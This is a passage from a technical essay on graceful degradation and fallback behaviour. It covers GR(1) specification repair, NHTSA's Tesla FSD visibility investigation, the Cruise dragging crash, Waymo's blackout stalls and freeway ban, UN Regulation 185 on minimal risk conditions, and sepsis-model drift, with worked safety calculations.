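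Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, look for a weaker specification that a controller can still satisfy. GR(1) is a restricted logical language that makes it practical to generate controllers. In one example, a pump in a coal mine must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because the pump could set off an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no controller can obey both rules.

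The crude repair deletes the false assumption and then one of the rules. Deleting the methane rule gives a pump that always runs, and deleting the water rule gives one that never does. It is better to weaken a rule than to delete it. The water rule

$$\Box(\text{high water} \rightarrow \text{pump})$$

where the box means "at all times", becomes

$$\Box(\text{high water} \land \neg\text{methane} \rightarrow \text{pump})$$

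The methane rule stays unchanged. The pump behaves as before except when both dangers are present, when the methane rule keeps it off. This is graceful degradation written as logic. However, logic alone can't determine which rule should take priority. Georgescu and colleagues point out that preferring the methane rule depends on knowing that methane explodes.

Their program searches for such changes automatically. It can add a condition to a rule, allow an alternative outcome, or replace "immediately" with "eventually". The researchers' own ranking placed its results above simple deletion in five small case studies, including a lift and traffic lights. That ranking favours results that keep both the guarantees and the assumptions as strong as possible.

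The preference for strong assumptions is questionable. In the mine, the program had encountered high water and methane together while the pump was off, so its final specification assumes that they never occur together while the pump is running. This formally preserves the original guarantees, but gas can enter a flooded mine whether or not the pump is on. If gas enters while the pump is running, the new assumption also fails, in the situation that could cause an explosion. The hand-written repair above is safer because it drops the assumption and keeps the full methane rule, so the pump must stay off when methane is present, even if the water is high.

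The search is also too slow to run during an emergency. For the mine pump, which has only three variables, the program went through more than 4,500 candidate specifications. Georgescu and colleagues suggest predicting likely violations and preparing the weaker specifications in advance. Engineers could decide, for example, that an aircraft that loses the runway centreline at a crossing may have a wider tracking error but must still travel at half speed and keep a safe distance from the edge.

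## Tesla's low-visibility warning and the federal defect investigation

The Collins safeguard falls back on the brakes, but many cars fall back on a human driver, who must be warned in time to take over. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch the road. Software that regulators call the degradation detection system is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether it does.

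Teslas used to carry radar as well as cameras. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, which glare doesn't affect and fog hardly weakens. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021 and introduced the detector as part of that change. The agency doesn't quote Tesla's reason for adding the detector, but removing radar took away a way to check the cameras. If radar detects a car ahead and the camera shows none, the disagreement reveals a problem. Without radar, the software has to judge whether the images are good enough from the images themselves.

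Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that Tesla dropped radar against its engineers' advice. NHTSA has obtained an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" and has asked for everything related to it, but hasn't described its contents.

### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024 after four Tesla crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. NHTSA's opening summary for this stage covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency is reviewing six more incidents.

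In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system had failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or had given no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version.

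"Might have affected" is a weak claim, since a warning that comes half a second earlier can affect a crash without preventing it. Three out of nine also isn't the updated detector's success rate, because drivers who get a good warning usually don't crash, so the nine cases leave out most of the times a detector worked. Measuring how often the detector misses degraded visibility would take a sample of all drives in poor visibility, including the uneventful ones.

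The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate would require knowing how far cars drove on FSD in fog, dust or glare. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by visibility.

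### Tesla's position

Tesla holds the driver responsible for supervision. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters, the company says drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary. Tesla also states in small print on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

Tesla also says its cameras have improved. According to NHTSA, the company said in an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Release notes from December 2024 mention better camera cleaning and handling of blocked views.

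If the claim about glare is right, one cause of the problem is gone. But fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the camera, so better processing can recover only part of the lost detail. Tesla would still need the detector, and would have to check its threshold again because a better camera changes which pictures count as degraded.

### What the regulator wants to know

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Together they cover most of a degradation specification, so the letter is a useful guide to what the builder of such a detector should have on file.

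| Part of a specification | What NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Conditions that weaken FSD, and conditions it cannot recognise |
| Quantity measured | How the system identifies an obstruction, for example from confidence scores |
| Limit | The cut-off value of each detector, and the confidence value that triggers each alert |
| Time allowed | The intervals from obstruction to recognition, alert and disengagement |
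| Required response | Every alert to the driver, and any braking, slowing or steering before disengagement |

None of the requests deals directly with the sixth part, the condition for returning to normal. This condition would matter on a tree-lined road, where glare can come and go every few seconds.

NHTSA requires Tesla to report four intervals separately: from an obstruction first coming into view to the system recognising it, from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. A single total would not show which step is slow. If recognition is slow, Tesla needs a better detector, but if the alert is slow to follow recognition, it may only need to change a rule.

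NHTSA requested counts of correct alarms, false alarms, correct non-alarms and missed detections for two versions of the detector, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training and test data contain, which matters because an overall score could hide poor results on dust.

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also asked what factors led to that decision and requested any study of its effect on safety and on drivers' ability to recognise that they must intervene. A driver looking away from the screen can hear a chime but can't see a colour change, so the effect on response times needs measuring.

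The letter's definition of a relevant crash includes any in which FSD was engaged at some point in the 15 seconds beforehand. A crash therefore still counts if FSD disengages 2 seconds before impact, even though the driver is then formally in control.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, Tesla asked for more time on eight of the requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended their deadline to 23 September. The eight include requests for the list of alerts and their trigger values, the details of each crash and the changes meant to reduce false detections. Answers to the requests about intervals, detection counts and the missing chime were still due in August.

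By early December 2026 there was no public sign of Tesla's answers, a recall or a decision to close the case. Tesla can request confidential treatment for business information, so some of the numbers may never be published. Electrek says an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, so this one could run until September 2027.

### How early the warning has to come

The distance a car needs after its cameras become unreliable is

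$$d = v\,(t_{detect} + t_{alert} + t_{driver}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The stopping distance is calculated as it was for the warehouse cart, except that the reaction time has three parts: the time the system takes to recognise the problem, the time it then takes to alert the driver, and the time the driver takes to respond.

Even if a car detects a hazard and alerts the driver instantly, a driver travelling at 31 metres per second (about 112 km/h) who needs 3 seconds to respond covers 93 metres before braking. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 69 metres, for a total of about 162 metres. If a stationary car is only 100 metres away when the alert comes, the driver has 7 metres left for braking and hits it at about 106 km/h.

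Each second the detector takes adds 31 metres. The total rises to 224 metres if detection takes 2 seconds, and would be 348 metres if it took the 6 seconds that aviation allows on a landing approach. On a wet road, where the car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the alert has to come 213 metres ahead even if detection is instantaneous.

These distances assume a stationary obstacle. If the vehicle ahead is moving steadily at 25 metres per second, the speed difference is only 6 metres per second, and a gap of about 21 metres is enough to slow down behind it. A late warning can therefore do no harm on many drives but still be disastrous when traffic has stopped inside a dust cloud.

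The calculation also suggests setting the degradation threshold so that the driver gets the warning well before the car loses its own ability to stop. NHTSA asked Tesla for the greatest distance at which its system detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Suppose fog gradually reduces that distance. Once it falls below 162 metres, a driver who is alerted when the car detects a stationary obstacle, and who takes 3 seconds to start braking, can no longer stop in time. The car may still be able to stop by itself until the detection range falls to roughly 70 metres, plus the distance it travels while the software reacts.

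Glare can arrive too suddenly for this, as when a car crests a hill towards a low sun. But the car can calculate the sun's position from a map and a clock, so it could slow down or warn the driver before reaching the top. Dust is harder to predict. If the detection distance could drop to 100 metres without warning, a driver who needs 3 seconds to respond is safe only below about 79 km/h.

### Why most alarms would be false

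Early warnings are easy to produce if nobody minds false alarms. Suppose visibility is degraded in 1 per cent of driving minutes, and the detector is right 95 per cent of the time in both degraded and clear conditions. These figures are invented, since Tesla's real ones are among those NHTSA requested. In 10,000 minutes of driving, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
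| Degraded minutes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clear minutes | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

There are 590 alarms, of which only 95 are real. In the notation of probability,

$$P(\text{degraded} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

So only 16 per cent of the alarms are real, although the detector is right 95 per cent of the time. The driver gets an alarm about every 17 minutes. Even most of the real alarms pass without incident, because there is usually no stopped car in the fog. A driver could reasonably conclude from experience that the warning means very little.

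The share of alarms that are real depends on how common poor visibility is. On a foggy morning when 30 per cent of the minutes are degraded, 89 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be real. Laboratory tests can be misleading for this reason. If Tesla tested the detector on 1,000 degraded and 1,000 clear scenes, 95 per cent of the alarms would be real, compared with 16 per cent on the road. The four counts are therefore useful to NHTSA only if it also knows the mix of conditions in which cars drive.

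A stricter cut-off would reduce the false alarms but miss more degraded minutes. If the detector were then right in 99.5 per cent of clear minutes but only 80 per cent of degraded ones, about 62 per cent of alarms would be real, and missed detections would rise from 5 to 20 in every 10,000 minutes. The system could instead wait for several detections in a row, but the car would meanwhile cover distance the driver needs. As with Pai's twelve images, repetition also does little against a lasting cause of error such as a smear on the lens.

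For every FSD update since April 2023, NHTSA requires Tesla to describe changes meant to reduce false detections and false braking related to poor visibility. Tesla must also report any resulting change in the number of real cases the system catches.

False alarms do less harm if the system responds mildly. On the day it sent the letter, NHTSA closed a separate 2022 investigation into 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. This gives some support to accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, provided the car slows only moderately. Unnecessary braking could still be dangerous in fog, where the driver behind may see the brake lights late.

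### The driver as the fallback

The 3 seconds in the time budget are an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. In the next table, each car travels at 112 km/h and the alert comes 162 metres before a stationary obstacle.

| Driver's response time | Distance needed to stop | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 131 m | No impact |
| 3 seconds | 162 m | No impact |
| 4 seconds | 193 m | 75 km/h |
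| 5 seconds | 224 m | 106 km/h |
| 6 seconds | 255 m | 112 km/h |

If the driver responds one second later, the car hits the obstacle at 75 km/h instead of stopping. An average response time would be a poor basis for the design, because the slow responses cause the crashes. If the average were 3 seconds and the distribution symmetrical, about half of drivers would hit the obstacle. The designers need a time within which nearly all drivers respond, including those who have been supervising an uneventful motorway drive for an hour.

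NHTSA asked Tesla for all its research on reaction times and the criteria it used to recruit participants. A test driver who expects a warning may respond much faster than an owner who doesn't. The agency also asked which activities are acceptable while FSD is on and how they affect the driver's ability to intervene.

Tesla could object that response time after an alert is the wrong measure, because a driver who supervises as instructed sees the fog and the stopped car and can brake without an alert. The system is meant to work this way, and for a fully attentive driver the alert is only a backup, as it is for the pilots in Pai's taxiing system.

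The first problem with relying on this is that the driver can't always tell what the camera sees. Electrek describes condensation forming between a Tesla's camera lens and its outer cover, which would leave the view through the windscreen clear. Glare can also affect a camera and a human eye differently. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had weakened FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene.

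The other problem is that drivers may not be paying attention. In its 2024 analysis of crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, NHTSA identified 211 in which the front of the car struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. NHTSA says such crashes happen when the driver is disengaged and the car meets something that Autopilot can't detect or respond to. The analysis doesn't establish how often drivers stop paying attention, because it looked only at crashes, and those involved a different system from FSD. But it does show that drivers can't be assumed to always pay attention.

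Tesla's publicity makes it harder to assume that drivers will pay constant attention. The letter quotes a company post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions". When a user asked whether they could text while driving with a new version, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". NHTSA asked whether each example matches what the system can do. A driver who believes these statements has little reason to watch more closely in fog, when the fallback has to work.

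In a separate investigation of traffic violations, NHTSA is examining reports that FSD changed into an opposing lane, giving the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene. A visibility detector can't help in these cases if the cameras have a clear view and the software makes the wrong decision.

A car can gain time by starting to slow down before the driver responds. If it reduces its speed by 2 metres per second every second from the moment of the alert, it is down to 25 metres per second when the driver brakes after 3 seconds. It stops 129 metres after the alert instead of 162, a saving equivalent to slightly more than one second of extra warning. A false alarm slows the car for a few seconds. The deceleration also alerts the driver, who can feel it without looking at the screen.

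If the driver never responds, the car has to keep slowing until it stops. Where it stops matters a great deal. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two fatal US crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged.

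## Robotaxis that stop: Cruise and Waymo

Other vehicles hit both of those Teslas from behind on freeways at night, and both drivers died. On 6 October 2025, according to Popa, a lorry clipped a Model 3 in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida and knocked it into a second lorry. On 31 October, a pickup truck ran into the back of another Model 3 in Mesa, Arizona. In its reports to the US regulator, Tesla blacked out the software version and its account of each crash, so the public can't tell whether the software stopped the cars, perhaps because a driver had not responded, or they stopped for some other reason.

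A robotaxi has no driver to hand over to, so when it can't continue it has to stop by itself. Engineers call the state it should reach a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip can't continue. Under SAE's J3016, the most widely used scale of driving automation, a level 3 system may need a person to take over, but a level 4 system, the kind a robotaxi needs, must reach the minimal risk condition on its own.

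The safety of a stop depends largely on the traffic behind the car. A driver who takes 2 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 118 metres to stop from 29 metres per second (104 km/h), but only 31 metres from 11 metres per second (40 km/h). A stationary car is therefore far more dangerous on a freeway than on a city street. On a city street it can still block an ambulance, and moving it to a better place can injure someone.

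### The Cruise car that moved again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, and dragged her 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries. These details come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), a reconstruction by Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University.

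According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after many kinds of collision and stay still after others, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software classified the collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over, although the woman was under it.

The software had lost track of her as a pedestrian before the impact, and the car's body largely hid her from its lidar. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software never classified them as part of a person. Investigators hired by Cruise found no hardware or software fault, but found that a mapping error had contributed to the decision to move.

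A cruder monitor ended the pullover when it detected that dragging the woman had made a wheel slip, and put the car into a degraded mode that slowed it to a halt. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres. Like the position monitors in the Collins taxiing system, this monitor worked without identifying what had gone wrong.

A simple comparison shows how sure the car should have been before moving. Let $p$ be the probability that someone is under the car or touching it, and $q$ the extra probability that another vehicle hits the car if it waits where it is. Moving at once is the better choice only if

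$$p\,H_{drag} < q\,H_{hit}$$

where $H_{drag}$ and $H_{hit}$ are the harm done in each case. Suppose the two harms are equal and that waiting 30 seconds on a slow street adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit. The car should then move only if it is more than 99.99 per cent certain that nobody is there. It could not have been that certain seconds after hitting something that its own software treated as a possible pedestrian. On a fast freeway, $q$ is much larger and a quick move is easier to justify.

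Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over, so the wait for their confirmation could have been short. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting could have avoided the dragging entirely. Koopman suggests that Cruise might have preferred a quick pullover because the company had faced heavy criticism for robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic.

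Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed still. It estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be between one and ten such collisions over 100 million miles, a distance that Waymo's fleet had exceeded by the end of 2025.

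### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo had the opposite problem in San Francisco two years later, when its cars stayed stopped for too long. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the city. According to Smart Cities Dive, the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later.

Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but according to the company's account of the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they may also ask remote staff to confirm that a choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some stopped in the road while they waited for an answer.

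City officials held a hearing on the outage in March 2026. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that they cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transport authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. The stoppage figure is the right one because it comes from Waymo's data, and Fortune reports that the company had only hundreds of robotaxis in the city. A car that stopped for two minutes at three junctions would count as three stoppages.

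Even so, the stoppages total more than 50 hours. If each one came before a successful crossing at a dark signal, about a fifth of the crossings involved a wait of at least two minutes. The true share may be lower, because a car could stop more than once before crossing or stop away from a junction.

People had to retrieve at least 63 of the vehicles by hand, and emergency crews moved at least two themselves. SFCTA says that at least three robotaxis directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from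 its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. Since the blackout, it has started giving its cars information about regional power cuts. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, told the hearing that Waymo can now send an instruction to the whole fleet, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo has also set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first and given its hotline staff more training. But its representatives declined to say how many remote staff it has for each vehicle, or when it would add enough capacity to answer faster.

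Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo paused the service that evening, hours after the power failed. Waymo's own explanation largely supports Koopman, because if the company had seen the same requests in smaller outages, it could have calculated the effect of a larger one.

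### When every car asks for help at once

Remote assistance is economical because cars normally need help at different times. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 robotaxis, each car asks for help once every 100 minutes and takes up one minute of a staff member's time, so on average 8 cars need help at any moment. If the cars run into trouble independently, the chance that more than 20 need help at once is below 1 in 10,000, so a team of 20 seems more than enough.

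In a blackout, the cars are no longer independent. Suppose each one now reaches a dark signal that prompts a request every 4 minutes. The fleet sends 200 requests a minute, and even a team of 140, seven times the generous one, can answer only 140. After $t$ minutes, the number of requests waiting and the delay for a new one are

$$Q(t) = (200 - 140)\,t, \qquad W(t) = \frac{Q(t)}{140}$$

After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue waits 4.3 minutes. After twenty minutes the figures have doubled.

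This simple model overstates the queue because a waiting car sends no further requests. If $w$ cars are waiting, the others send $(800 - w)/4$ requests a minute. The queue stops growing when that rate equals the 140 requests a minute the team can answer, which happens at 240 waiting cars and a wait of 1.7 minutes. These figures, however, depend on each answer taking one minute. If gridlock doubles that time, the team can answer only 70 requests a minute, and the queue settles at 520 cars with a wait of more than 7 minutes.

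The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free them in a particular order, which can add further delays on real streets. He has also seen companies use inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would. The model leaves out urgent requests stuck behind routine ones, and it assumes that every car can reach the staff. But Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage also knocked out cellular networks. One event can therefore raise the demand for help and cut the connection to the people who provide it.

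Waymo's decision to reduce the number of requests is sensible. If the cars in the example skipped confirmation at four out of ten dark signals, they would send 120 requests a minute and the team of 140 could keep up. The added risk depends on how often the staff correct a car's choice. If they do so once in 1,000 requests, about 7 of 7,000 unconfirmed crossings would involve a mistake that someone would otherwise have caught. Waymo would need to know the correction rate before deciding that its cars can do without confirmation.

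An instruction about dark signals may also be of little use in a different emergency, such as an earthquake, when the cars might request help with rubble, damaged roads and people directing traffic by hand. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should respond to the blackout by demanding proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. A failure-mode benchmark for this would have to test the whole fleet. The company could simulate every car requesting help within a few minutes while half have no connection, and count how many block a junction.

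The fleet also needs its own degradation threshold. The company might, for example, stop accepting new trips once the wait for remote help exceeds 30 seconds, and park every car that can still move. With the figures above and a team of 140, the wait would reach that limit in less than a minute and a half. The threshold would specify when to follow Koopman's advice to suspend the service early, before the cars are too stuck in traffic to park.

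### California closes the freeways to Waymo

A regulator can also impose a degraded mode on a whole fleet. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on the state's freeways. Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's finding that the freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones.

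Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, attributes the order to two incidents in the previous week. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo says that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that there were no collisions.

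Similar incidents in May had already led Waymo to pause its freeway rides nationwide. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, and in late July it resumed the service after updating its software. A little over three months later, the cars entered a construction zone again, so the evidence for resuming service was apparently too weak.

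This time the DMV will decide when the restriction ends. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that Waymo must first provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operating domain. By 18 November the department had given no timeline. Waymo had also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the company plans to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

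The published condition contains no number. If the DMV wanted 95 per cent confidence that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the work zones it meets, it would need 3,000 independent encounters without an entry, by the rule of three. Test drives with a specialist could supply these if Waymo counted every intervention that prevented an entry as a failure. The encounters would also have to be at different work zones, because a thousand cars passing the same well-marked closure would provide little more evidence than one car.

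The restriction makes some trips longer and moves traffic to streets with more pedestrians. But it keeps driverless cars off the roads where wrong turns into work zones and stops in live lanes are most dangerous.

### What the United Nations requires

UN Regulation No. 185, which the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted in June 2026, sets conditions for approving automated driving systems in cars, buses and lorries. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the countries in the underlying treaty on 30 July. The Regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of that notice. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had expected it to take effect in about a month. A parallel text covers countries outside the treaty, including the United States.

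The drafting documents of 2026 replace "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition". One amendment from May, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' database of vehicle rules (*ADS*, 2026), changes "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is more accurate because, as Koopman pointed out in his account of the Cruise crash, a minimal risk condition never had to be the one with the least risk. But it also sounds less demanding, since almost any stop mitigates some risk, and people are less likely to ask whether the car could have stopped somewhere safer.

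According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance, the Regulation's performance rules specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it must end up. Under the proposed guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. The guidance's examples of acceptable end states range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space.

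SAE reads the rules more strictly in one respect. Its *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that a car leaving its operating domain must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not the system relies on a person to take over. SAE's *ADS* (2026) also notes a gap in the reporting duties. A manufacturer must report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition it needed to reach, but not when the car reaches one in an unsafe place, and the Regulation does not define an unsafe place to stop. If a stop at a dark junction counts as a mitigated risk condition, a manufacturer could leave hundreds of such stops out of its reports of failed fallbacks.

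Manufacturers must also explain how they choose test scenarios, including ones in which the system has to start a fallback response. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by a company that sells testing software, lists three kinds of situation that the scenarios must cover: normal driving, critical situations that require prompt action to avoid a crash, and failures of the vehicle's own systems. The blackout is hard to classify under this scheme. Each Waymo car was in working order and most were in no danger of crashing, so for a single car this was close to normal driving, but the support that all the cars shared had failed.

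### Should every stop count?

Smith had argued before the blackout that some stops should not count as minimal risk conditions. In an essay published by Stanford CIS (2022), he distinguishes between the condition a car can attain, given everything that has gone wrong, and the condition people should expect of it. The expected condition allows for limits in the road and the rest of the vehicle, but not in the automated driving system. He illustrates the difference with three cars that stop in a traffic lane.

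| Why the car stops in its lane | Could a fully working driving system have done better? | Does the stop meet Smith's standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Its driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | No | Yes |
| A blizzard makes the road impassable | No | Yes |
| A collision with a deer destroys its sensors | Yes, it could have reached the hard shoulder | No |

The car that hit the deer may have done the best it could. Smith still wants the stop to count as a failure, though he doesn't say that the maker is necessarily to blame. His minimum standard requires a car to stop outside the active traffic lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it.

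Smith argues that if the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach, every system that manages to stop has reached it. A level 3 system that halts in its lane when the driver doesn't respond would then qualify as level 4, erasing the distinction between the two levels. A fixed standard avoids this, and it also prevents a manufacturer from lowering expectations by leaving out a backup power supply. Smith admits that it is hard to draw a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, since a part such as a brake actuator could belong to either.

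Many of the San Francisco stoppages would probably fail this test. A competent human driver could have crossed the junction or pulled over, except where gridlock left no room. Before the blackout, Smith wrote that level 3 is arguably the better label for Waymo's cars if they merely pause in a live lane to wait for help when a human driver would not.

The Cruise crash is a harder case for a rule in favour of leaving the lane. Strictly, the rule doesn't support the manoeuvre that dragged the woman, because a person under the car is part of the driving environment and prevents a safe move. But the software had not recognised that she was there, so it could not apply the rule correctly. Smith's standard therefore works better for judging stops afterwards than as an instruction to the car. A car should stay still if its software can't rule out a person underneath, even if the stop then counts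 as a failure.

This difficulty is the best argument for leaving the choice to the manufacturer's safety case, a structured set of claims and evidence that a system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer can weigh a stop in the lane against a pullover for each kind of road and fault, while no short rule can cover every combination. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the parallel global text, and authorities may demand audits, demonstrations or more tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, Japan's representative similarly said that the UN rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests.

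A safety case can also account for blocked traffic. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* proposes 12 criteria for deciding whether an automated driving system is ready for release, including predicted collision risk and "impeded progress". But a safety case depends on assumptions that can become outdated. Waymo's confirmation requests were a reasonable precaution for a small fleet, but they became a hazard as the fleet grew and the company did not update them in time.

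The two approaches are compatible. A manufacturer could decide how each car should stop and still have to count every stop that falls below Smith's standard and keep them under a limit per million miles. Waymo's smaller outages would then have produced a rising count of cars stopped at dark junctions, and the company and the DMV could have acted on it before December 2025.

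## Hospital prediction models: noticing that the patients have changed

Like Waymo's confirmation rule, a hospital's prediction model can become outdated without any change to its code, because the patients or their treatment change. The monitors for taxiing aircraft look for individual unfamiliar images, but in a hospital each patient may look ordinary even when the mix of patients is new. Hospitals therefore have to compare groups of patients over time.

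### The sepsis alerts at Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The University of Michigan's hospital used a sepsis model from Epic, which sells electronic health record software. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a limit. The hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute this decision to false alerts, which arose because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

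Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, measured the increase in alerts. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the model raised 953 alerts a day among 10,159 patients, or 9 per cent. Three weeks after, it raised 1,363 among 6,634, or 21 per cent. Part of the rise in the percentage came from the fall in patient numbers, as hospitals had cancelled planned operations and sent healthier patients home. The same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have been 14 per cent. The rest of the rise could have come from sicker patients, false alarms or both, and the study did not measure the model's accuracy.

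Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. The hospital might have noticed the problem sooner by tracking the share of patients with an alert. Across the 24 hospitals, that share had stayed at 9 or 10 per cent for eight weeks before the first cases, then reached 15 per cent in the third week of the pandemic. A limit of 12 per cent would have triggered a warning about a week before Michigan's pause.

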